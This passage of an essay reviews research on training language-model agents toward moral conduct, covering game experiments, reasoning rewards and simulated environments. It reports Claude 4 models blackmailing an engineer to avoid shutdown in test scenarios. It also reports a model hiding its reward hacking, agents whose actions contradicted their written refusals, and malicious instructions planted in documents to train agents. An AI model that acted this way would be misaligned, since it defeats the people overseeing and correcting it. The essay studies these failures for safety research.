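The agent plays as it was trained to when α is 0, and the classifier alone determines its actions when α is 1. The agent's weights don't change. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the other scores are relative to an agent that picks actions at random.

| Agent | Points | Power | Violations | Disutility |
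|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 | 177 |
| Trained for points, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 | 102 |
| Trained for points, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |

Steering at a strength of 0.5 removed the extra misconduct that came with training for points, but it also removed most of the extra points. At full strength, the agent played no better than chance. Each steered agent targeted only one kind of violation, so the violation figures understate the effect on the targeted kind. Full steering against killing cut the killing score from 162 to 50, and full steering against deception cut the deception score from 142 to 65.

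The agent in the last row was trained throughout with a conscience like the one in Jiminy Cricket. It kept 93% of the points, far more than the steered agents, and its overall misconduct was only slightly higher than theirs. Mujtaba and colleagues present steering as the better method, and it was better at reducing particular violations. The agent trained with a conscience probably kept more points because it had thousands of steps in which to find ways of earning them without doing harm, while steering could only overrule an agent that had not learned any.

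Steering agents away from one harm sometimes encouraged another. When agents killed less, they tended to deceive and spy more, apparently because lying was often the milder alternative to violence in the games. An outcome reward that omits some harms could have the same effect.

Mujtaba and colleagues also used the method in reverse, steering the agent with a conscience towards violations. Its rates of killing, deception and intended harm rose almost to those of the agent trained only for points. Moral training therefore gives little protection if someone else controls how the agent's actions are selected.

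### Moral payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

Most of those experiments used text classifiers to make the moral judgments. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead computed the reward from the moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a language model with only 2 billion parameters.

The payoffs are harsher than in the version described earlier. If both players cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 4, and the other gets 0. The two moves appear in the prompt as "action1" and "action2", without any mention of cooperation or the game's name. The prompt includes the payoffs, both players' moves in the previous round, and a question about which action would achieve the "highest possible score in points". The model must answer with only the name of an action, so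 a judge has no reasoning to read.

The main opponent played tit for tat, copying the other player's previous move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes, each with five rounds followed by one update to the weights. An answer that wasn't one of the two actions earned −6. Tennant and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

They compared four rewards. The selfish reward is the agent's own payoff. The utilitarian and deontological rewards work as described earlier, with a penalty of 3 for defecting against a previous cooperator. The combined reward adds the selfish and deontological ones. This is what a single move earns if the opponent repeats its previous move:

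| Reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, the selfish reward is 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating, at 6 compared with 4, because defecting raises the agent's own payoff by 1 but lowers the other player's by 3. The combined reward is also higher for cooperating, since the penalty reduces the payoff for defecting from 4 to 1. Against a defector, the combined reward is higher for defecting, and the deontological reward is the same for both moves.

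The agents mostly learned the behavior their rewards favored. The selfish agent learned to defect nearly all the time, and the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate with its opponent. The agent with the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall but avoided defecting against cooperators. The deontological agent also almost never defected against a cooperator, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward did not favor cooperating with defectors. Results were similar when two models trained against each other, with somewhat more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

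The selfish agent's policy was poor in the long run. If tit for tat opens by cooperating, an agent that always defects scores 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 8 over five rounds. An agent that always cooperates scores 15. The selfish agent seems to have learned which action scores highest within a single round, so these experiments are weak evidence about learning from delayed consequences.

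Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could undo selfish play. They trained agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then switched to the utilitarian or the deontological reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, though not to the level of agents trained on moral rewards from the start. The paper reports that in later tests the retrained agents played much like those agents but fell further short of the two moral standards than they did.

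The moral agents learned to give up points even though they were always prompted to score as many as possible. Training on the moral reward had changed the weights enough to override the instruction. Instructions alone had no measurable effect, because the original model rarely gave a valid answer, even when told to act as a utilitarian or to return kindness.

### Did the agents learn a value or a habit?

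An agent that values the total payoff should change its move when a different move produces a larger total. It never has to do this in the training game, because cooperating raises the total whether its opponent cooperates or defects. An agent that values the total therefore behaves the same way, and earns the same reward, as one that has merely learned to cooperate.

To see what the agents had learned, Tennant and colleagues tested them on four other games with different payoffs. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" and used an opponent that moved at random. If that opponent picks each move half the time, the average total for both players is:

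| Game | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 |

In the first three games, constant cooperation is at least as good as defecting, so only the last game can show whether the agent learned the utilitarian value or just a habit of cooperating. In that game, both players get 4 if both "defect" and 1 if both "cooperate", so defecting is the considerate choice. The utilitarian agent still cooperated almost every time, and it did especially badly there by its own standard.

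The deontological agent kept its rule almost perfectly in all the games. Tennant and colleagues found that its moral regret, the gap between the best possible moral reward and the reward it received, was very small. But in defective coordination, keeping the rule means refusing to defect after the opponent has cooperated. This leaves both players worse off on average, so the agent was still following the rule in a game where it no longer served its original purpose.

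Further tests suggested that the names and positions of the moves mattered too. When Tennant and colleagues reused the names from training but swapped their meanings, the selfish agent kept choosing action2, which now meant cooperating. This made it look highly moral, while the morally trained agents looked worse. Rearranging the payoff table usually made little difference. But when the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish agent cooperated about as often as it had previously defected, apparently because cooperating was now in the corner where defecting had been.

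The successful transfer to new names is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because action3 was always the cooperative move and had the lower number, as action1 did in training. When prompts mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, the deontological agent still tended to choose action3. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have learned to pick the lower number.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the deontological agent used information about the previous round in the new games. It mostly defected after the opponent had defected and cooperated after the opponent had cooperated. The agents also behaved much as before when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. In a scenario about cleaning a shared flat, with no numbers, their choices were closer to random but still leaned the way they had been trained. The agents seem to have learned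 more than a fixed answer, but not a full moral principle.

The same problem could arise in a more realistic simulation. If the clinic the supplier made a promise to is also the first customer on the list in every training week, the supplier's agent may learn to serve whoever is listed first. The designer has to vary such details and include weeks in which the usual action does harm.

### Copying choices that a moral formula recommends

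Another way to use a moral formula is to solve the game in advance and train the model to copy the answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained it on 400 worked examples for a selfish agent and, separately, on 400 for a moral one. Each example contained a prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, followed by step-by-step reasoning and the best strategy. In their version of the game, the second player sees the first player's move before responding.

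The moral agent follows a Kantian idea, that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Its formula is

$$U(x) = (1 - \kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

where x is the agent's strategy and ŷ is how it expects others to play. The first term is its expected payoff against such players. The second is its payoff if the other player used the same strategy as the agent. Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5, so the two count equally.

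Suppose mutual cooperation pays 75 each and mutual defection 30 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. The agent is equally likely to move first or second. It expects people to cooperate 33% of the time when they move first, 28% after it cooperates and 11% after it defects. Always defecting earns an average of 43.2 against typical people but 30 against a copy of itself, so its moral score, the average of the two, is 36.6. Cooperating when moving first and copying the other player when moving second earns 36.5 against typical people but 75 against a copy of itself, for a moral score of 55.8. The selfish agent should therefore always defect, while the moral agent should choose the second strategy.

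Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. It returned cooperation in 98% of cases, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment. The trained moral agent returned cooperation every time under five of the six sets of payoffs, but only 32% of the time under the remaining set. In that set, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the other player got 10. If everyone exploited whoever moved first, each player would average 50 over many games, which is more than 45, so defecting scores higher under the formula.

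Unlike the utilitarian agent of Tennant and colleagues, this agent adjusted to the payoffs, probably in part because it learned from hundreds of different payoffs instead of one set. Lu and colleagues also picked 80% of its examples from cases where other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different choice. But GPT-4o is a far larger model, and its examples included the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that copying examples works better than training on reward.

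These agents also acted out of habit. The selfish agent always opened by cooperating, even though defecting would have earned more given what it said it expected from others. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperating was the best opening move in too many of its training examples. They also tested the agents on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. According to the paper, a Kantian should propose an unequal split and accept any offer. The moral agent always proposed an equal split and accepted unequal ones only about half the time.

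Some of the training carried over to a different kind of task. In a simulated market with two competing sellers, under instructions that implicitly encouraged collusion, the moral agent charged less than either the selfish agent or the original GPT-4o, though still more than the competitive level. Simply telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral had not produced consistent choices even in the original games.

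An agent can learn by copying only in situations that someone can solve beforehand, because every example needs a right answer. Nobody can compute the best possible week for the parts supplier. With an outcome reward, the designer only has to score the weeks that the agent produces.

### Penalties that leave the weights unchanged

An agent can also face penalties during an episode without any training that changes its weights. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a simulated social network in which language models choose memes to post and earn "karma", which represents upvotes. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or fabricated claims. The simulator is set to remove 30% of harmful posts, and the instructions warn the agents that harmful memes may be removed.

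In a tournament between ten models, removals did not deter harmful choices. Agents picked a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a round with a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one.

The figures do not establish that removals made the agents worse, because they pool agents whose overall rates of harmful choices ranged from 21.7% to 91.7%. The agents with the highest rates also had the most posts removed, so they are overrepresented in the rounds after a removal. This explains only part of the gap. If every agent had kept to its own average rates and ignored the previous round, the pooled figures would have been about 50% after a removal and 45% after a clean round.

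Agents may also have learned nothing about harm from some removals. The winning agent chose harmful memes in 21.7% of rounds, so at a 30% removal rate it should have lost a post in about 6.5% of rounds. It lost one in 16.7%, so the simulator was presumably removing other posts as well.

For nine of the ten agents, harmful memes earned less karma on average than good humorous ones. The agent that chose the most harmful memes came last with about 32,000 karma, roughly 25,000 less than it would have had if those memes had earned as much as its good humorous ones did on average. In separate tests, Sakib and colleagues put agents under added pressure, which included telling them they would be eliminated if they missed a karma target. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. They did so from the first round, and their choices showed no clear trend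 over the rounds.

A penalty shown to a model during an episode changes its conduct only if the model already tends to respond to such information, whereas a training reward changes the model's weights. The −3 that Gemma2 received for defecting against a cooperator never appeared in its input, but the updates made that move less likely in later rounds. The meme agents had access to their removals and karma, but their weights did not change between rounds.

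Sakib and colleagues did not train the agents on karma. Harmful memes earned less karma on average, so such training might well have reduced them. But the agents would have been learning which memes earned less because of moderation, and with a low enough removal rate the same reward would have taught them to post the harmful ones.

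## Does rewarding conduct work better than teaching moral reasoning?

The agents in these games learned which moves scored well, but nobody taught them why those moves were better. That may be partly why some of them kept up a habit in games where it did harm. An alternative is to teach a model moral reasoning, in the hope that if it understands why promises matter, it will keep them in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

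### Two rewards in the same game

The closest direct comparison is a September 2026 preprint, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* It trained language models with 27, 9 and 8 billion parameters to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. One version of each model earned only its own payoff. A second also earned a duty-based reward for its moves, and a third instead earned a score for its reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model acting as judge.

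The trained models then read 30 short stories about topics such as scarce medicine, corruption and whistleblowing, and chose one of four actions in each. Every action had ratings from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. A model's score was the average rating of the actions it chose, so lower was better. The models also read the same stories with hostile role instructions, which told them to adopt an unscrupulous role or disregard ethics. The table shows how much their scores worsened under these instructions, averaged over five of them.

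| Training | Gemma, 27 billion | Gemma, 9 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Own payoff only | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Payoff and action reward | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Payoff and reasoning reward | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

At 27 billion parameters, both moral rewards removed about four fifths of the damage, while training on the game's payoff alone barely helped. The two moral rewards differed by only 0.001, far less than their margins of error of about 0.04. The action reward did slightly better on the 9-billion model and the reasoning reward on the Llama model, but these differences are also well within the margins of error. The 27-billion model trained with either moral reward was still susceptible to an instruction to play a named fictional character, scoring about 0.13 under that instruction, compared with 0.265 for the untrained model.

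Training with either moral reward also lowered the 27-billion model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong, from 78.0% to 66.5%. Training with the payoff alone lowered it only to 77.5%. The model's answers were still readable, so its judgments had changed and not just its formatting. It is odd that rewarding good moral reasoning would lower accuracy at all, let alone exactly as much as rewarding moves. The 9-billion model's accuracy rose by about two points, so the loss may be specific to one model. Still, the result shows that a model can make better choices in stories while getting worse at judging right and wrong.

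The preprint also reports a larger experiment on the 27-billion-parameter model, with 205 stories and five random seeds. This time a quarter of the training episodes included hostile role instructions, though not the named characters used in testing. Scores worsened by 0.175 without training, 0.045 with the action reward and 0.030 with the reasoning reward. They worsened by 0.168 with the same exposure to hostile instructions and a random reward that matched the judge's score in range (0 to 4) and frequency. The benefit of the reasoning reward must therefore have depended on what the judge was scoring.

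The result for the action reward is harder to interpret and provides little evidence about rewarding conduct, because the model almost never did anything for the reward to correct. It already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and the action reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. The preprint suggests that rare rewards may still push training in a useful direction. Training the model on the payoff alone with the same hostile instructions would test this, but the preprint reports no such run.

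The preprint has one author, and the ratings in the stories reflect a single research group's judgments. Nobody measured how well the raters agreed or validated the judge. Choosing an action in a story is also closer to answering a question than to running a supplier for a week. It's reasonable to conclude that both rewards can make a model harder to corrupt, but not that either is better.

### Articulate models and committed models

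The preprint's most interesting claim is that a smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, learned to say ethical things without doing them. The preprint calls this difference the "articulacy-commitment gap". The judge's scores for this model averaged 0.56 and varied by only about 0.01 across training. Under hostile instructions, the version trained on reasoning worsened by 0.057, compared with 0.037 for the version trained on actions.

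The near-constant scores fit only part of that explanation. Training strengthens answers that score above average, so if every answer scores about 0.56, training can teach the model neither moral language nor moral conduct. More likely, the model could already write moral prose that satisfied the judge, regardless of how it then acted, so the reward did not push it to change.

The source of the 2-billion-parameter figures is also doubtful. The preprint credits them to Tennant and colleagues, but their model, as described earlier, produced no reasoning for a judge to score. In the larger Gemma models, the judge's scores varied more and the disadvantage of the reasoning reward disappeared, which the preprint takes as a sign that the gap closes with scale. The Llama model doesn't fit this pattern well, because the judge's scores varied less for it than for the 9-billion Gemma model, yet the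 reasoning reward did better on it. The gap at 2 billion parameters is therefore a plausible hypothesis with weak evidence.

The distinction between being able to recognise moral reasons and being disposed to act on them doesn't depend on these numbers. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* draws this distinction and notes that either can exist without the other. One version of the supplier's agent might write an excellent account of why the clinic is entitled to its part and then sell the part. Another might ship it every time and, when asked why, say only that the clinic's order came first. A judge who rated the agents on their explanations would prefer the first, although the second serves the clinic better.

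*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* describes agents that can act through software, based on several leading models, that wrote refusals in line with policy but acted in ways that didn't match them. A test based only on the written refusals would rate such agents as safe.

### Teaching Claude why

The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) largely blame gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats where the model had no tools to act with. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, adds that when a smaller model was given a scaled-down version of the alignment training, misconduct fell only slightly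 and soon stopped falling.

The researchers measured misconduct with three "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 engaged in the misconduct 22% of the time on average.

First, the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios. They used a language-model judge to remove any example in which the assistant took the unethical option. The training reduced misconduct to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the examples resembled the test. Selecting examples with the preference model, which normally supplies the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was a poor measure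 of good conduct in this setting.

The researchers then produced new examples by telling the model to consider things like honesty, established rules and its own uncertainty, and they deleted these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in these examples, as it had in the earlier ones, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

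| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The advice examples in the last row did as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, though they had about a twenty-eighth as much text and resembled the test much less. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant asks why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout and suggests acting quickly only where the action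 is easy to reverse.

Good explanations mattered more here than the choice of topic. To make the examples, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct after training was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

The experiment compared examples with reasons to examples without them, and the model learned both kinds by imitation. These results therefore don't show that teaching reasoning works better than rewarding conduct. The 15% figure comes from copying accounts of good conduct, whereas with outcome rewards the model would try many actions and each would be scored by its effects. Kutasov and colleagues say they have also used the same scenarios in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they give no figures. By "reasoning" they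 mean the explanation that a user can read, since the model's private thinking was switched off.

Training on test-like scenarios reduced misconduct in the test but barely changed it in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. This matters for the design of environments because a supplier's agent trained on a thousand similar weeks could look reliable in another such week and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations.

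Kutasov and colleagues added variety to reinforcement-learning environments built around harmful requests by including descriptions of tools and more complicated background instructions. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for it. Conduct in the honeypots still improved faster than with the plain environments. The improvement was small but noticeable, which is encouraging for a change that takes so little effort. These results don't settle how Claude behaves elsewhere, and Anthropic later published simulated deployments in which AI agents still behaved in concerning ways.

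### Scoring the words along with the choice

*MoralReason*, from November 2025, bases most of its reward on the model's choice, so it doesn't test rewarding reasoning alone, even though its title describes the method as "reasoning-level reinforcement learning". In each dilemma the model picks one of two actions and earns 3 points for the one that fits the chosen moral theory, −1 for the other and −3 if its decision is unclear. It earns another 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords that it uses, up to 2 points.

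Because of the cap, keywords can't make up for a wrong choice. A wrong choice with every keyword earns −1 + 2 = 1, while the right choice with none earns 3. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four choose the same action, their rewards differ only through keywords, and the update favours answers with more of them. A model that has already learned the right choices would therefore keep learning to add words like "duty".

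The study trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 119 dilemmas and tested it on 50 others. A score from 0 to 1 measured how strongly the model's choices favoured one moral theory over the other two. The score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training towards virtue ethics produced no improvement, perhaps because the model already favoured it.

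These gains are large, but the study reports the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined, so its final version was worse than the reported one. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which action each theory favours, so the model may have learned Claude's version of deontology. No run used only the choice reward or only the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether the keyword reward helped.

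Rewarding a model for what it writes can have effects beyond the training conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data for an OpenAI model with difficult conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. They used written criteria for each conversation to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

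When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the improvement disappeared. The model apparently had to be rewarded for handling hard cases well, not just shown them. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that gives it impossible coding tasks and checks whether it cheats. Hostile role instructions also did less damage to the new model. In one comparison, they lowered its average score by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the ordinary model.

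This counts against the strong claim that rewarding text produces only better text. For example, the model became less deceptive when using tools, even though no reward targeted its tool use. But some of the tests also score text against rubrics, so they may share biases with the training reward, and the average gain on tests built from real users' conversations was only 3.6 points. The model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%, though refusals didn't explain most of the improvement. And because the rewards judged whole responses, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewarding good reasoning from that of rewarding good conduct.

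### Is it worth using both?

The argument for teaching reasons is that they apply to cases no example covers. An agent that has learned only to ship reserved parts has no guidance when the clinic asks it to keep an equipment fault confidential, but it might work out what to do if it had learned why people rely on each other's word. The advice examples support this, since a model that had only discussed other people's dilemmas behaved better when it faced its own.

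The argument for rewarding conduct is that an agent can't earn the reward by talking. In the supplier's log, the sale to the second buyer scores −100 under the obligations baseline however well the agent explains it. Conduct learned this way can also carry over to other environments without any moral language. *Pedagogical Games* trained a language model only on games made of numbers, and its harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35%. The reduction depended heavily on the choice of game. It occurred after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, but not after two-player games of reciprocity. The game also had to suit the model's ability.

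I find no conflict between these arguments once teaching reasons is separated from paying for them.

 

Kutasov and colleagues taught reasons by having a model imitate examples, which gives it no score to maximize. Scoring a model's reasoning gives it an incentive to write whatever the judge rates highly. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* itself cites earlier work in which a model learned to hide its reward hacking when training put pressure on its reasoning.

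This suggests teaching reasons by example first, then rewarding conduct based on the event log, without scoring the reasoning. Developers could still read the reasoning to learn why an agent acted as it did, and they could trust it a little more if training hadn't rewarded the agent for making it sound good.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of teaching moral reasoning first would survive later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution and then ran reinforcement learning in environments aimed at preventing harm. The benefits of the documents lasted, and conduct kept improving. But those rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents. If the supplier's log doesn't record a kind of harm, the outcome reward will keep favouring conduct that the agent has learned reasons against, and it will also strengthen any excuses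 the agent writes along the way. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, and they say the methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

None of these studies combined examples that give reasons with rewards computed from an event log. A fair test would start with four copies of one model. One would get no moral training, one would learn from examples with reasons, one would get outcome rewards, and one would get both. All four would then run simulated businesses unlike those used in training, and a program would score what happened to the customers. If reasons help good conduct generalise, the copy trained with both should beat the copy trained with outcome rewards alone, and by the widest margin in the least familiar businesses.

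## Can a language model simulate the consequences reliably enough to train on?

The hard part of building those simulated businesses would be simulating the people in them. A program can track the supplier's stock and money with a few rules. But the agent also writes emails, so the simulation has to produce the clinic manager's reply and determine whether she looks for another supplier and what happens to her patients.

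Programmers rarely write all this by hand. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) note that every new environment takes substantial engineering, so they use a language model as the environment instead. In one of their examples, an agent looked up a customer, and the model had no record to consult, so it made up an address, a date of birth and a membership level. In τ²-Bench, a revised version of the customer-service benchmark described earlier, a language model plays the customer. A model could play a bank, a courier firm or a regulator in the same way.

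### Three ways to compute the next state

A simulator is whatever computes the next state of the environment. In a simulator written as code, selling the reserved part might lower the stock by one, add 500 to the bank balance and mark the clinic's order as unfilled. Anyone can read these rules, and the same action in the same state has the same result unless the designer adds randomness. But the simulated clinic can do only what somebody programmed it to do.

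A language model can instead write each state during the episode. It reads what has happened so far and the agent's latest action, then writes the result, including any emails from the clinic. This method can handle almost any action the agent tries, but each result has to be consistent with earlier events. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The deletion may produce no visible output, but if the agent tries to open the file many steps later, the simulator has to report that it no longer exists.

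In a third design, a language model writes a program in advance, and the program then runs by fixed rules. This costs much less than hand-written code and keeps track of the state just as well. The program's mistakes are more consistent than those of a model that improvises. If the program never marks the clinic's order as unfilled, breaking that promise has no consequences in any episode. But a developer who spots the faulty line can fix it permanently.

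### How often do models get the next state wrong?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately language models predict single steps in simulated environments, using 400 steps from 167 environments, such as a login system and a fund manager's records. The environments were programs, so running the code gave the correct answer. For each step, a model received the full current state, the agent's action and the code for that action, then predicted the reply the agent would see and every change to the state. The model made a state-transition error if applying its predicted changes did not produce the exact next state.

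The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. The table shows the range of their results.

| Changes the step should make | Next state exactly right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

Across the steps that changed anything, the models were right only 10% to 23% of the time. Letting them reason before answering raised the range to 19% to 25%. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model specifically for this task. It beat all seven models overall, but it was also nearly always wrong on steps with five or six changes.

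Some of these errors would not affect a moral score. An exact match can require the precise second the program ran, which no model could know. Such values occur in 23–28% of the failures on steps with three or more changes. Even if we count all of those failures as correct, the six models with published counts got 58–70% of these steps wrong.

The models often missed side effects. For example, when a piece of equipment was returned, the program updated four values and added a log entry. Five of the six models whose answers the paper describes left out the log entry. When the models failed on steps with three or more changes, they omitted 68–79% of the new items they should have added.

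An agent often couldn't have noticed that anything was wrong. On steps with three to six changes, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 81.5% of the time but the right state only 14%. The supplier's agent might likewise read "Order shipped" while the clinic's order stays open in the log.

These tests were easier than real simulation in some ways. The models were given the full state and the code, which nobody could supply for a person such as a clinic manager, and an error in one step never carried over to the next. The tests were also stricter than a moral reward needs to be, because a single wrong detail counted as failure. Newer models may do better.

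### Small errors over a long episode

Suppose a much better simulator gets each step right with probability 0.98. If its errors are independent, the probability that a 30-step episode is wholly right is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

so nearly half of the episodes contain at least one error. To get 95% of episodes wholly right, the simulator would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step. On a larger set of steps that Liu and colleagues tested, the best model got 81% of single changes right. At that rate, ten such changes in a row would all be right about 12% of the time.

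In practice, errors are not independent, since a model that misapplies a rule once will probably misapply it again. An episode also doesn't have to be entirely correct to give a useful score, because many errors affect details that the reward never uses. But one early error can make the score wrong even if the rest of the simulation is correct. For example, if the simulator stops treating the part as reserved on Monday, it may score the sale as honest.

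### Training an agent in an imagined office

Training in an imperfect simulation can still work, at least for office tasks. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to imitate simulated examples of office work with programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that use one program and tested it on tasks that use two or three. In one version of the training, the model o4-mini simulated the office software, while in another Qwen used the benchmark's real software.

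| Training | Two-program tasks | Three-program tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus practice in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Surprisingly, the simulator outperformed the real software, which Li and colleagues suggest is because the simulator gave better feedback. The real software returned short, fixed error messages, whereas o4-mini explained the problem, for instance that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. Such help makes learning easier, but it also makes the simulation less realistic. If an agent in a simulated clinic is always told which promise it is about to break, it may learn to wait for a reminder.

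The gains were smaller on τ²-Bench, where reinforcement learning in simulation raised the same model's average from 40.1 to 42.8. Li and colleagues didn't compare this with training in the real environment. They acknowledge that they covered only a few kinds of task and that the simulation may differ systematically from real deployment.

None of these tasks was a moral one, and training on moral tasks may tolerate less inaccuracy. An agent can learn to use a calendar from roughly accurate responses because most of them still lead it to the right buttons, but whether a sale harmed anyone may depend on a single entry in the log. The reward also came from o4-mini, which judged from the episode's history whether the agent had completed the task. If o4-mini had generated something false earlier in the episode, it had no independent record to correct the error.

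### Which errors favour bad conduct?

Random errors in the simulation mostly add noise, as they do in a judge's scores. Under the obligations baseline, keeping the promise scores 300 and selling the part scores −100. If the simulator swaps the two results in 10% of episodes, the averages become 260 and −60. Training needs more episodes to detect the smaller gap, but it still favours keeping the promise.

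The results are worse if the errors lean one way. Suppose the agent sells the part and apologises, and in a fraction f of episodes the simulated clinic replies that the delay is no trouble and agrees to a later date. The log then shows no breach and no missed appointments, so the sale scores 500. Selling beats keeping the promise if

$$500f - 100(1 - f) > 300$$

which means that f is above two thirds. If real clinics forgave only one such sale in ten, the sale would actually be worth −40 on average. More training would only make the agent surer of the wrong choice.

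Simulated people may be too forgiving, though this needs to be measured. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and the same models then play the wronged customers. The opposite would also be a problem. If a simulated clinic never forgave the agent, the agent would learn that apologising and offering a new date are pointless.

The missing side effects in *EnvSimBench* are a more concrete reason for concern. A simulator will probably record the payment, because that is the point of the sale. But if it tends to omit side effects, such as the clinic's unfilled order and idle machine, the score will include the profit and leave out the harm. An agent could learn to benefit from this without any strategy for deceiving the simulator, though agents can also exploit such errors deliberately.

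### When a program runs the world but a judge scores it

A simulator can run by fixed rules while a judge decides the moral part of the score. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes one such system. A language model receives a planned task and a list of the files, messages and records that each tool may read or change, then writes a Python program that simulates the tools. Automatic checks repair or discard faulty programs. The resulting programs use so little memory that a server can hold 10,000 environments in less than 2.5 gigabytes.

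To train for safety, the researchers added attacks. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as an unauthorised transfer. In others, the user's request is innocent, but a document or message that the agent reads contains malicious instructions. The reward depends on the kind of task:

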